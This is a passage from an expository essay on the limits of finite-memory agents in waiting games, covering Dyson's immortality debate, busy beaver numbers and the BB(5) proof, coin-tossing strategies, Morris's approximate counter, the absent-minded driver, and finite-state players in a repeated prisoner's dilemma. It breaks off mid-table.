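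Living forever is not much use to a creature that can't tell an infinite number of moments apart. Dyson called immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory", because the creature would eventually have to erase every trace of its origins to make room for new experiences. A digital memory can't grow forever if the number of atoms is fixed, so he suggested an analog memory, which stores information in a continuous quantity such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, the creature can measure the angle to more digits, and the number of digits grows as the logarithm of time.

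Even this very slow growth is enough for a counter. Giving each of t^(1/4) moments its own state takes (1/4) log₂ t bits. If the precision of the angle improved in proportion to t, one angle would gain a bit every time t doubled, which is four times what the counter needs. The creature would never have to repeat a state, though it would have little room for anything else. Dyson accepted that such a memory would severely limit how fast an immortal civilisation could acquire permanent new knowledge.

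Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), replied that life can't be eternal in any ever-expanding universe, barring exotic gravitational effects. They argue that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter, energy and information, so its memory is finite too. To keep learning or begin new calculations, it has to erase old data, which produces heat. Computation without erasure might go on for ever with finite energy, at least mathematically, but only finitely many of the computations would be distinct. They don't think this "eternal reshuffling of the same data" counts as life.

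A finite machine can keep behaving in new ways for ever if it keeps receiving new observations. Krauss and Starkman rule out an endless supply of these too, by calculating that each particle able to absorb or scatter light will receive only finitely many photons from the cosmic background over all future time. Eventually no more arrive, and the machine's observations are the same every day.

They also object that hibernation needs an alarm clock. Like the sleeper, the clock has to run at some minimum temperature and use energy. Every clock made of finitely many particles also eventually fails, and if it fails while everyone is asleep, nobody wakes up to repair it.

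Dyson, Krauss and Starkman all define life as a material system that acquires, stores, processes and uses information, according to NASA Goddard's abstract of Dyson's talk *Life in the Universe*. In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson concluded that Krauss and Starkman are right about digital life but that analog life might survive. Krauss and Starkman's argument assumes a system of fixed size, with a fixed gap between its lowest energy levels and the rest. Once the temperature falls far below that gap, the system can no longer change state. Dyson's counterexample is a cloud of dust grains that spreads out as it cools. The number of quantum states available to each grain grows with the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so the cloud's memory has no upper limit.

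The point about fixed memory still holds under this reply, because the cloud avoids repetition only by endlessly acquiring new states. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of the failing alarm clocks, and it requires a universe that keeps cooling. Krauss and Starkman point to evidence that the expansion is accelerating. If a constant energy of empty space drives the acceleration, the temperature can never fall below a fixed minimum, and a finite supply of energy can sustain only finitely many moments. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), citing a later work by Dyson, also reports that his scenario fails if the acceleration continues. Whether it will continue depends on the nature of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) describes many competing models of dark energy, and in most of them life cannot last forever.

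Even Krauss and Starkman accept that civilisations could last 10^50 to 10^100 years or more, depending on the cosmology and the biology. Numbering every day in 10^100 years takes 341 bits.

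## When does the busy beaver function set the limit?

The busy beaver function sets the limit for an agent with few rules but unlimited paper. The prisoner with an endless wall, who amounts to a Turing machine, is such an agent. Because her writing can keep growing, she can use the same rule many times without repeating herself.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine of this kind can run and still halt. Some Turing machines with n control states and two symbols, 0 and 1, run forever when started on a tape of all 0s. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes. The step that halts the machine counts, but the halted condition isn't one of the n states. Quanta Magazine (2025) calls the control states rules, since each state is one row of the rule table.

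An agent can turn a halting machine into a policy for a waiting game by running it one step a day, waiting until it halts, and then leaving. BB(n) is therefore the longest finite wait that n control states allow. A machine that never halts gives the worst policy, which is never to leave.

The longest-running two-state machine that halts has this rule table:

| Control state | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
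|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, halt |

It starts in state A and uses only four cells, numbered here from left to right.

| Day | Control state | Cell | Symbol there | Tape after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
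| 4 | B | 2 | 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 2 | 1 | 1 1 1 1, halt |

The machine is in state A on days 1, 3 and 5, but its tape is different each time, so it isn't in a loop. A finite-state machine with two waiting states and a stopping state can wait only two days.

### The first five values

| n | BB(n) | As a wait | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | One day | (immediate) |
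| 2 | 6 | Six days | Radó |
| 3 | 21 | Three weeks | Shen Lin and Radó |
| 4 | 107 | Three and a half months | Allen Brady |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | About 129,000 years | The bbchallenge Collaboration |

The first value is easy to find because a one-state machine that doesn't halt at once keeps moving in the same direction over blank cells forever. Later values took much longer. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and Brady published its value twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but no one could show that every other five-state machine either halts sooner or never halts. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

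*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration found that value. A five-state rule table has ten entries. Each entry either halts the machine or gives one of 20 combinations of symbol, direction and next state, so there are 21^10 tables, or about 16.7 trillion. The proof fills in an entry only when the running machine first reaches it. Tables that differ only in entries the machine never reaches then count as one, which helps cut the number of machines to 181,385,789.

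The proof has to show whether each of these machines halts. A computer can run the halting ones to the end. Many of the others fall into repeating loops, which a separate check detects. For almost all the rest, the proof gives a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine can never leave, so it never halts. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them falls into an infinite loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, whereas watching a finite-state machine with five states for five days is enough to tell whether it will ever stop.

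In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a version of the whole argument that the proof-checking program Coq could verify. Tristan Stérin, who had started the collaboration, presented the paper at STOC 2026, a leading conference on the theory of computing, according to the June issue of BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter *TMBR* (2026). BusyBeaverWiki reports that by 25 July 2026 there was a second machine-checked version, in the proof assistant Lean, and that Marcelo Fornet had translated most of it with the AI model Claude.

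The five-state champion turns out to do simple arithmetic. From time to time its tape holds a single unbroken block of ones, with the head just to the left of it. If the block contains x ones, its rule table leads to one of three results:

- If x is divisible by 3, the next block has (5x + 18)/3 ones.
- If x leaves remainder 1, the next block has (5x + 22)/3 ones.
- If x leaves remainder 2, the machine halts.

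A blank tape is a block of length 0, and the blocks that follow have 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284 ones. The last length leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and the machine halts after using 12,289 cells. It runs for so long because the head crosses each block many times while building the next one, and because none of the first fourteen block lengths leaves remainder 2. If the remainders were random, that would happen about once in 290 attempts.

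### Six control states

Nobody knows BB(6). In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than

10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1

steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers. 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and 10↑↑h is a tower of h tens. The decimal in 8.1 means that the number lies between a tower of eight tens and a tower of nine. To read the whole expression, start on the right. 10↑↑8.1 gives the number of tens in a second tower, and the value of the second tower gives the number of tens in a third.

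Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* and Shawn Ligocki's comment on it explain how one more state can make such a difference. The record machines all work much like the five-state champion. In each round, they calculate a new number, check its remainder, and either halt or start another round. To get the new number, the five-state champion multiplies, an earlier six-state record holder raises a number to a power, and the current one builds a tower of powers.

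According to BusyBeaverWiki, 1,214 six-state machines were undecided at the end of February 2026, meaning no one had proved whether they halt. By 30 October, 608 were left, counting equivalent machines only once. Much of the faster progress in September came from AI solvers, according to the wiki. Whether several of the remaining machines halt depends on hard problems in number theory, so the count may never reach zero.

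### Why no program computes BB

A proof by contradiction shows that no program can find BB(n) for every n. Quanta Magazine describes the procedure as listing the machines, running them all, discarding those that will never halt, and recording the longest run among the rest. The discarding step is difficult because it requires recognising every machine that will never halt.

Suppose a program could calculate BB(n) for every n. Then some Turing machine P could start with a block of n ones and finish with a block of BB(n) ones. Say P has p control states. We can use it as one part of a larger machine that starts on a blank tape:

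1. The first part writes k ones. It has one state for each, so k states.
2. The second part doubles the block, to 2k ones. This takes some fixed number of states, d, however long the block is.
3. P replaces the 2k ones with BB(2k) ones.
4. The last part erases these ones, one per step, and halts at the first 0. This takes one state.

Where one part would halt, the larger machine goes to the first state of the next part, so joining the parts takes no extra states. The counts d and p include any states needed to move the head into position. The whole machine has k + d + p + 1 states. Since d and p are fixed and k can be any number, we can choose k = d + p + 1, which gives the machine 2k states.

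Step 4 alone takes more than BB(2k) steps, because the machine has to erase BB(2k) ones and then read the 0. So a machine with 2k states halts after more than BB(2k) steps. By definition, no halting machine with 2k states can run that long, so P can't exist.

With any computable function f in place of BB, the same construction gives a machine with k + c states, for some fixed c, that halts after more than f(2k) steps. Once k is at least c, BB(2k) is larger than f(2k), and a small change to the construction covers the odd numbers. So BB(n) eventually exceeds every computable function, including the Ackermann function.

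The busy beaver function is also directly connected to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Blanchard and colleagues point out that anyone who knew BB(n) could run an n-state machine for that many steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never halt. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem in general.

### Definite numbers that mathematics may not reach

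The busy beaver function is uncomputable, meaning that no single program prints the right value for every n. Armstrong calls the busy beaver numbers themselves "extremely uncomputable", but each one is an ordinary whole number. There are only finitely many n-state machines, and of those that halt, one runs at least as long as all the others. A one-line program can print BB(5), and some program prints BB(6), though nobody knows which one.

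One reader of Armstrong's post would answer Omega's offer of 1 − r with r = 1/BB(Graham's number), using an enormous number from combinatorics. This works if Omega accepts a description, because the description picks out exactly one number. It would be useless in Hell, where the agent has to recognise the right day when it comes.

The axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), from which nearly all of mathematics follows, can't establish the value of BB(n) from some n on, provided that they are sound. Aaronson explains this with a Turing machine that goes through all possible proofs from the axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. Suppose this machine has n states. If the axioms proved that BB(n) equals some particular number, they could also prove that the machine is still running after that many steps, and so that it never halts. They would then have proved their own consistency,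 which is impossible for consistent axioms of this kind by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The smallest known machine whose behavior the axioms of set theory can't settle gives an upper limit on the number of states at which the axioms first fail to determine the busy beaver function. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, asked whether this number is around 10, closer to 1,000,000, or even higher, and built a machine with 7,910 states. By August 2025 others had reduced this to 432. Four more records followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, two of them with the help of ChatGPT. The last, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Since the value of BB(5) has been proved, the axioms first fail somewhere from 6 to 215 states. Adding the axiom of choice, which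 mathematicians usually include, doesn't change this number. Aaronson had earlier conjectured that it is no higher than 20, and after the 2025 record for BB(6) he wondered whether it might be 7, 8 or 9.

BB(215) is still a definite number, and stronger axioms may settle cases that ZF leaves open. For example, adding the axiom that ZF is consistent lets us prove that a machine searching for a contradiction in ZF never halts.

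### Testing Armstrong's claim

*Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* ties an agent's best possible result to its busy beaver number, which Armstrong describes as the longest a finite-state agent can last without falling into an infinite loop. For a machine with n states that sees the same thing every day, this is n − 1 days, which is easy to calculate. Radó's busy beaver numbers apply to machines with an unlimited tape. Armstrong limits his claim to agents that gain no resources in Hell, and an agent that keeps taking fresh paper is gaining resources. His condition therefore rules out the case in which the busy beaver function would matter, unless the agent arrives with an infinite supply of paper.

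Suppose the agent has n control states and a strip of paper with m cells. Together they have at most n·m·2^m configurations, so by the repetition argument an agent that ever leaves must do so within n·m·2^m days. The best policy can be computed in principle by running every rule table for that many steps and keeping the one with the longest run that halts.

If an agent with n control states and m cells of paper can't sense where the paper ends, its wait can't exceed n·m·2^m days, a limit that comes from the paper, or BB(n) days, a limit that comes from the rules. With five control states and 18 cells, the first limit is about 23.6 million days, about half of BB(5). With 19 cells it is about 49.8 million days, and from then on BB(5) is the lower limit. The five-state champion needs 12,289 cells to reach BB(5), and more paper than that can't lengthen the wait of an agent with five control states.

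With six control states, the amount of paper, m, sets the limit in any universe like ours. BB(6) is the lower of the two limits only if m is at least roughly the logarithm of BB(6). BB(6) is a tower of tens, and taking its logarithm removes only one of its many tens, so m would still have to be far larger than 10^120 bits, Lloyd's highest estimate for the memory of the observable universe. Although the six rules would fit on a postcard, no physical agent could get anywhere near a wait of BB(6) days.

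An agent with few rules can do much better if it can sense the end of its paper, because it can write a binary count along the strip and leave when the strip is full. Endless paper has no edge to mark a stopping point, so the rule table alone has to determine when the agent leaves.

Program size and working memory are therefore separate limits, and a policy can use little of one while wasting the other. The five-state champion's program fits in 44 bits, because there are fewer than 2^44 five-state tables, but it uses more than 12,000 bits of paper to wait 47,176,870 days. A counter can wait as long with 26 bits of memory, because 2^26 is 67,108,864, but its program has to contain the number at which it stops. A counter that used all 12,289 of the champion's cells could wait for a number of days that is 3,700 digits long.

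| Agent | Program | Working memory | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state champion | 44 bits | 12,289 cells, plus control state and head position | 47,176,870 |
| Counter with the same wait | 26 bits for the number, plus rules for counting | 26 bits | 47,176,870 |
| Best known six-state machine | 56 bits | More than the universe could hold | More than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 |
| Brain-sized counter at Bekenstein's limit | Rules for counting, and a way to detect that the memory is full | 2.6 × 10^42 bits | Less than 10↑↑4 |

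A number just below the brain-sized counter's limit has about 7.8 × 10^41 digits. A tower of only four tens has more digits than that, and the six-state machine's wait is a tower whose height is itself too large to write out. The six-state machine can wait longer only because its supply of paper is unlimited. With a brain-sized amount of paper, it would run out of space before it halted.

### What an agent with unlimited paper can know

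Armstrong's claim holds for an agent with a fixed number of rules and an unlimited supply of paper. The longest such an agent can wait is BB(n) steps, and no general method can find the policy that achieves it. With such a method, we could compute BB(n) for any n by running the policy and counting its steps, but BB is not computable.

An agent can still sometimes know that its policy is the best for its size. An agent with five control states can copy the busy beaver champion and know that no other five-state policy waits longer. Before 2024, it could have followed the same policy without knowing this. Nobody yet knows which policy is best for six control states. For 215, no proof in ZF can identify the best policy, because such a proof would also give the value of BB(215).

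Armstrong's remark that some agents may do far better than others by pure chance also makes sense here. An agent might have the rules of a record holder, or those of a machine like Antihydra, one of the undecided six-state machines. Antihydra starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies it by 3/2, rounding down. It also keeps a tally that starts at 0, goes up by 2 when the number is even and goes down by 1 when it is odd. The machine halts if the tally ever falls below zero. If even and odd numbers turn up about equally often, the tally tends to rise, so an agent that followed these rules would almost certainly never leave, though nobody has proved this.

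For another undecided machine, BusyBeaverWiki gives an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of repeating a pattern forever as it shifts along the tape. In the game that pays 1 − 1/k for leaving on day k and −1 for never leaving, a policy with a 2/5 chance of ever leaving has an expected payoff below −0.2, while leaving on the first day pays 0. The gamble is even worse in the Heaven-and-Hell game, where never leaving is infinitely bad.

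A cautious agent will want a policy it can prove will stop. The Ackermann function, which Armstrong suggests, meets this condition. It runs through a series of operations, each of which repeats the one before: multiplication is repeated addition, powers are repeated multiplication, and towers are repeated powers. Its value is 2↑↑5 − 3 for the inputs 4 and 2, and 2↑↑↑5 − 3 for 5 and 2, where the triple arrow stands for repeated tower-building. Calculating either value takes a finite number of steps, so an agent that calculates it and then counts down the days is certain to leave.

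Even with a small machine, certainty can require a very long wait. Blanchard and colleagues give 2↑↑↑5 as a lower bound for BB(6), so some machine with six control states runs longer than the Ackermann value for 5 and 2 before it stops. An agent with more states can choose larger inputs or a faster-growing function. But if it uses a computable rule to set how long to wait with n control states, then for every sufficiently large n some other n-state policy waits longer and still stops. The agent can't in general calculate how much longer.

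## Can chance do the work of memory?

A machine that can toss coins can wait a long time without counting the days. Suppose it leaves each evening with probability p and otherwise stays another day. It needs only one waiting state and one stopping state. If W is its average wait, then W = (1 − p)(1 + W), because with probability 1 − p it stays a day and is then back where it started. Solving this gives

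W = (1 − p)/p days,

which is 99 days if p is 1/100 and 999,999 days if p is one in a million. A deterministic machine with two states can wait one day at most.

The repetition argument doesn't apply here, because a coin toss is an observation that varies, although it carries no information about what day it is. The coin has to be outside the machine, because a program that imitates coin tosses is deterministic and runs on the machine's own memory, so the deterministic limit would still apply.

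If the machine can use a coin with any bias, it has no best policy. Halving p, the daily probability of leaving, more than doubles the average wait, from 1/p − 1 days to 2/p − 1, but setting p to zero means never leaving. This is the original puzzle with a choice among probabilities instead of days. It also arises when payoffs have a ceiling. In the game that pays 1 − 1/k for leaving on day k, a machine that leaves with probability 1/100 each day, starting on day 1, gets about 0.953 on average, and any smaller positive probability does better.

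Armstrong's claim that randomness inside the agent makes no difference holds for an agent that considers finitely many policies, but not for one with two states and an unlimited choice of coins. One commenter on *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* proposed asking God for a large number of dice, each with as many sides as the agent can specify in the time available, and leaving only if every die shows a 1. With six ten-sided dice, that happens on average once in a million throws, so the dice replace a large number that the agent can't store. The commenter noticed that the options are finite again, because the agent can specify only so much in the time available.

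### Waiting for heads

An agent that can toss only fair coins can produce unlikely events by waiting for several heads in a row. If it tosses one coin a day and leaves after k consecutive heads, it needs k waiting states, one for each streak length from 0 to k − 1, and a tail sends it back to 0.

Let E_k be the average number of tosses the machine takes to get k heads in a row. It first needs k − 1 heads in a row, which takes E_{k−1} tosses on average, and then tosses once more. Half the time it is finished, and half the time it starts over. So E_k = E_{k−1} + 1 + E_k/2, which simplifies to E_k = 2E_{k−1} + 2. Starting from E_0 = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and in general 2^(k+1) − 2.

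| Waiting states | Longest wait without coins, in days | Average wait for a streak of heads, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,097,150 |

A machine that has ten bits of memory and tosses a fair coin once a day can use 1,023 of its states to wait an average of 2^1024 − 2 days, a number with 309 digits.

No machine with k waiting states and one fair toss a day can wait longer on average than the streak machine and still be sure to stop. We can show this by ranking the machine's waiting states by the expected wait from each. The expected waits of the two states that may follow a given state must average one day less than its own, so at least one of the two ranks lower. The wait is longest if that one is the next state down and the other is the top state, as in the streak machine. With fair coins there is again a best policy,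 and it is easy to write down, unlike the busy beaver's.

The drawback is that nobody can predict when the machine will leave. A machine waiting for ten heads has about a 4% chance of leaving within 100 days, an even chance of leaving by about day 1,420, and about a 5% chance of still waiting after 6,000 days. After the first few days, the chance that it is still waiting halves roughly every 1,412 days.

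The chance of still waiting falls geometrically like this for every finite machine that is sure to stop. If the machine has n states, some run of at most n − 1 tosses leads it to stop from any state it can reach. Let s be the smallest chance, from any of these states, that it stops within the next n − 1 days. Then the chance that it is still waiting after j periods of n − 1 days is at most (1 − s)^j, and its average wait is at most (n − 1)/s days. The expected payoff is therefore finite if the payoff grows in proportion to the wait. If the payoff doubles every day, the expected payoff can be infinite, as it is for a machine that leaves with probability 1/2 each evening.

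### Dai's infinite average

Wei Dai, another commenter on Armstrong's post, doubted that anyone needed busy beaver numbers. He said that in the game where the agent names a number and Omega gives it that much utility, the agent could draw its number at random from a distribution with an infinite average, which would make its expected utility infinite. Armstrong asked whether a bounded agent could do this.

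Dai replied with a recipe. Write a 1 on a piece of paper and start tossing a coin. Write a 0 after every head, and hand the paper to Omega at the first tail. If the paper runs out, ask Omega for more. The expected payoff is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 10 + 1/8 × 100 + …

Each term is five times the one before, so the sum has no limit. Armstrong then cited a theorem that bounds the numbers an always-halting machine of a certain kind can produce from a blank tape. Dai thought the theorem did not apply to his procedure, because the procedure never halts if every toss is a head, although it halts with probability 1. Armstrong accepted this and called the solution "solid".

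He conceded more than he needed to. The agent rarely needs more paper, since the numbers average two digits in length and only one in 1,024 has more than ten. But the infinite average payoff depends entirely on those rare long numbers. If the paper has room for ten digits and the agent stops when it is full, the expected payoff is about 2.2 million, whereas an agent that fills the same paper with nines gets 9,999,999,999.

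The scheme does work if Omega supplies the paper, as Dai stipulated. It also works without paper if Omega lets the agent dictate the digits one at a time. A machine with one waiting state can then say "zero" after every head and stop at the first tail. Omega records the number, and the payoff grows tenfold with every step, so the limit on payoffs proportional to the wait doesn't apply.

In Hell, the agent can't pass the number to anyone, so if it uses Dai's recipe to pick a day, it has to store that day itself. Without new resources, an agent that is sure to stop has a finite average wait. So a bounded agent can't carry out Dai's scheme in the waiting game, which answers Armstrong's question.

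Armstrong also objected, on grounds that don't depend on memory, that the agent could add 1 to whatever random number it draws, so there is still no best distribution. Dai asked what it means for one infinite average to be better than another. Armstrong suggested taking the average of the difference between the two payoffs, though he thought some pairs would remain impossible to compare. That method isn't needed to show that adding 1 is better, because it gives a higher payoff however the coins fall. When Omega pays 1 − r, no distribution has an infinite average, but Dai set that version aside because he didn't think it corresponded to any real-world problem.

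### Counting roughly

An agent that wants to know roughly how long it has waited can also save memory by flipping coins. *Counting Large Numbers of Events in Small Registers* (Morris, 1978) describes a method Morris devised at Bell Laboratories for a program that had to count many kinds of event at once. The program had eight bits for each count, so an ordinary counter stopped at 255. According to *Optimal Bounds for Approximate Counting* (Nelson and Yu, 2020), he was counting three-letter combinations for a spellchecker and needed 26^3 = 17,576 counters.

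Morris first considered tossing a coin at every event and counting only the heads. After 400 events the register holds about 200, and doubling that number gives an estimate within 40 of the truth about 95% of the time. But the method is inaccurate for small counts. After a single event the estimate is either 0 or 2, an error of 100% either way.

His solution was to store roughly the logarithm of the count. In the simplest version, the register X starts at 0, and each event raises it by 1 with probability 1/2^X. The estimate of the count is 2^X − 1. The first event always raises the register to 1. At the second event, the machine tosses one coin and raises the register to 2 if it lands heads. Suppose it does. At the third event, the machine tosses two coins and raises the register only if both land heads. Otherwise the register stays at 2, and the estimate of 3 is correct. If the register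 also stays at 2 at the fourth event, the estimate is still 3, which is one too low.

| Events so far | Chance that X = 1 (estimate 1) | X = 2 (estimate 3) | X = 3 (estimate 7) | X = 4 (estimate 15) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 19/32 | 17/64 | 1/64 | 4 |

The average estimate always equals the true number of events. When the register holds X, each event has a 1/2^X chance of moving it to X + 1, which raises the estimate by 2^X. Each event therefore adds 1 to the estimate on average.

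Individual estimates can be far off, with a standard deviation of about 71% of the true count. Flajolet (1985), in *Approximate Counting*, worked out the exact distribution for a register that starts at 1. After 1,024 (2^10) events, the register holds 9, 10 or 11 in 92% of cases, so the estimate is usually within about a factor of two of the true count.

Morris reduced the error by making the steps smaller. In his main example, an event raises the register from v to v + 1 with probability (30/31)^v. An eight-bit register can then count to about 130,000, with an error of less than 24% about 95% of the time. The table of 255 probabilities takes extra space, but thousands of counters can share it.

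How little memory could such a counter use? Nelson and Yu give the answer to within a constant factor. If the estimate must be within a fraction ε of the true count N, except with probability δ, the number of bits has to grow as

log log N + log(1/ε) + log log(1/δ),

unless an exact counter would take less. They show that Morris's counter achieves this if it counts exactly while the numbers are small and its step size is right. The logarithms are to base 2. Counting exactly to 10^80 takes 266 bits. The simplest version of Morris's register would stand at about 266 by then, and storing that number takes nine bits.

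Greater reliability also takes little extra memory. In one of Nelson and Yu's bounds, reducing the chance of failure from one in a thousand to one in a million adds about one bit, where earlier analyses would have added about ten. Halving the permitted error adds two bits. Their proof that no counter can do much better starts by converting a randomised counter into a deterministic one that uses no more memory but fails more often. If the randomised counter were too small, the deterministic one would still work with less memory than any deterministic counter needs, which is impossible.

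Morris's counter is a compromise between the exact counter and the streak of heads. Suppose the waiting agent updates an eight-bit register once a day, with Morris's probabilities, and leaves when the register reaches 255. It will wait about 350 years on average, with a standard deviation of about 45 years. With an exact eight-bit counter, it would leave after 255 days. An agent with the same memory that waits for 255 heads in a row takes about 10^77 days on average, with a standard deviation about as large as the average.

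### The absent-minded driver

Sometimes an approximate count isn't enough, because the agent has to stop at exactly the right moment. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look the same to him, and at either of them he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

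A fixed rule gets him at most 1. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets the motel. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is better, because it gets him home a quarter of the time and to the motel a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.25. If he continues with probability c, his expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²,

which is highest at c = 2/3, where it is 4/3. With one bit of memory he could continue the first time and exit the second, and get 4. Chance therefore earns him 1/3 more than the best fixed rule, and a remembered bit would earn him 3 more.

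The coin helps even less on a longer road. If home is the 17th exit and every other outcome is worth nothing, his best rule is to continue with probability 16/17 at each exit. This gets him home about 2.2% of the time, whereas five bits of memory would get him home every time.

The driver has to toss at the exits, because a toss in the bar only chooses between the two fixed rules, so its average payoff can't exceed 1. Piccione and Rubinstein say that a decision problem involves absent-mindedness if a single run can take the agent through two situations it can't tell apart. They prove that without absent-mindedness, some fixed rule always does at least as well as any randomised one, a result they credit to a 1957 paper by John Isbell. This is because the agent then meets each situation it can distinguish at most once per run, so its expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probability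 of each action there, and a straight line is highest at one end. The driver may meet the same situation twice, which puts c² in his payoff and allows it to peak at a probability between 0 and 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein were more interested in what happens when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders his plan. Suppose he can't randomise and has decided to continue. He expects to pass both exits, so when he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 2, while his plan is worth only 1. He therefore wants to change the plan, though he has learned nothing since he made it in the bar and his preferences haven't changed.

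The difficulty remains if the driver can randomise. If he continues with probability 2/3 at each exit, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so at any exit he believes he is at the first with probability 3/5. If he can then choose a new probability for this exit and any later one, he calculates an expected payoff of 1.6 from keeping 2/3 and 1.8 from switching to 1/3. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 from the start would average only 1. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise on the road is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns about 1.19 on average, less than the 4/3 he would get by continuing with probability 2/3.

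Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They argue that the driver at an exit can decide only what to do there and has to take his behavior at the other exit as given. If he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, then exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar.

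Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that this assumption is plausible but not the only one possible. They asked why a driver who changes his mind now should assume that the change has no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances later, and they thought that different ways of modelling the driver could be reasonable.

For a finite-state machine, Aumann and colleagues have the better case. If the driver could adopt a new rule at the first exit and still have it at the second, his state would have changed, and that change would be a bit of memory. He could use it to get home every time. Without it, he can't make a change that lasts. If he expects to repeat the same reasoning at both exits, he is choosing one rule for the whole trip, so he should maximise 4c − 3c² and will choose 2/3 again. The 5/9 comes from supposing that a new rule would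 govern the later exit while his belief about where he is stays the same, even though that belief depends on the rule. Piccione and Rubinstein note that whether he is at the second exit depends on what he does, whereas standard decision theory requires the two to be independent. They also agree that the driver should commit himself to the plan that is best before he sets out.

### When a lone agent should toss a coin

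In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) gives two reasons an agent might randomise even when no opponent is trying to outguess it. First, an agent that isn't sure what to do should choose the best option it knows of, which may involve chance. Second, an agent with finite memory can provably do better with a random device, even if it is otherwise ideal and can work out the best course of action without effort.

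This second reason applies to the driver, who still needs the coin even though he has worked out his best plan perfectly. An agent with plenty of memory wouldn't need one. The expected payoff of a randomised policy is an average over all the ways the coins could fall, so some sequence of tosses gives at least the average payoff. The agent could write down that sequence and follow it instead of tossing a coin. But it would have to keep its place in the list, which the driver can't do.

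This argument shows that limited memory is the only reason for a lone agent to randomise when expected payoffs are finite, but it fails when they can be infinite. Dai's recipe has an infinite average, although every number it can produce is finite. An agent that judges policies by expected utility would therefore prefer the recipe to any fixed number, however much memory it had. Icard's first reason might cover this exception, since randomising looks like the best option there.

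Limited memory also doesn't by itself make randomising worthwhile. Someone who has forgotten which of two drawers holds the key, and may open only one, does just as well by opening the left one as by tossing a coin. Isbell's result covers this case because the person makes the choice only once. Even absent-mindedness doesn't always make a coin useful. If the motel were worth 2 or more to the driver, he would do best to continue every time.

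The coin becomes useful if the person can keep searching but can't remember which drawer they have tried. Someone who always opens the left drawer will never find a key that is in the right one. Choosing at random each time takes two attempts on average, compared with one and a half for someone who remembers. With a thousand drawers, random search takes an average of 1,000 attempts. Working along the row takes an average of 500.5, but the searcher needs ten bits of memory to remember the last drawer opened.

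## Can an inability to count make cooperation rational?

Less memory never helps an agent acting alone, but two players can both do better if neither has enough memory to count the rounds of their game. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, T.

Suppose two players each get 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both know from the start that they will play 100 rounds. Neither can retaliate after round 100, so both defect in that round. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning leads back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each player ends up with 100, though each would have had 300 if both had always cooperated.

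The result doesn't depend on the players reasoning backwards. If two strategies lead to any cooperation, there is a last round in which someone cooperates. That player could defect from that round on, gaining a unit immediately and losing nothing later, because the other player was going to defect anyway. So the two strategies aren't an equilibrium. Neyman notes that every equilibrium of this game leads to defection in every round, whereas people in experiments sometimes cooperate.

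The argument assumes that a player can always follow its current strategy up to some round and defect from then on. A player with too few states may be unable to do this.

### Ninety-nine states for a hundred rounds

Suppose both players use grim trigger, and either may replace it with any deterministic machine that has at most 99 states. While a machine cooperates with grim trigger, it receives the same input every round. By the repetition argument, it must either defect by round 99 or never defect.

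| First defection | Total against grim trigger over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
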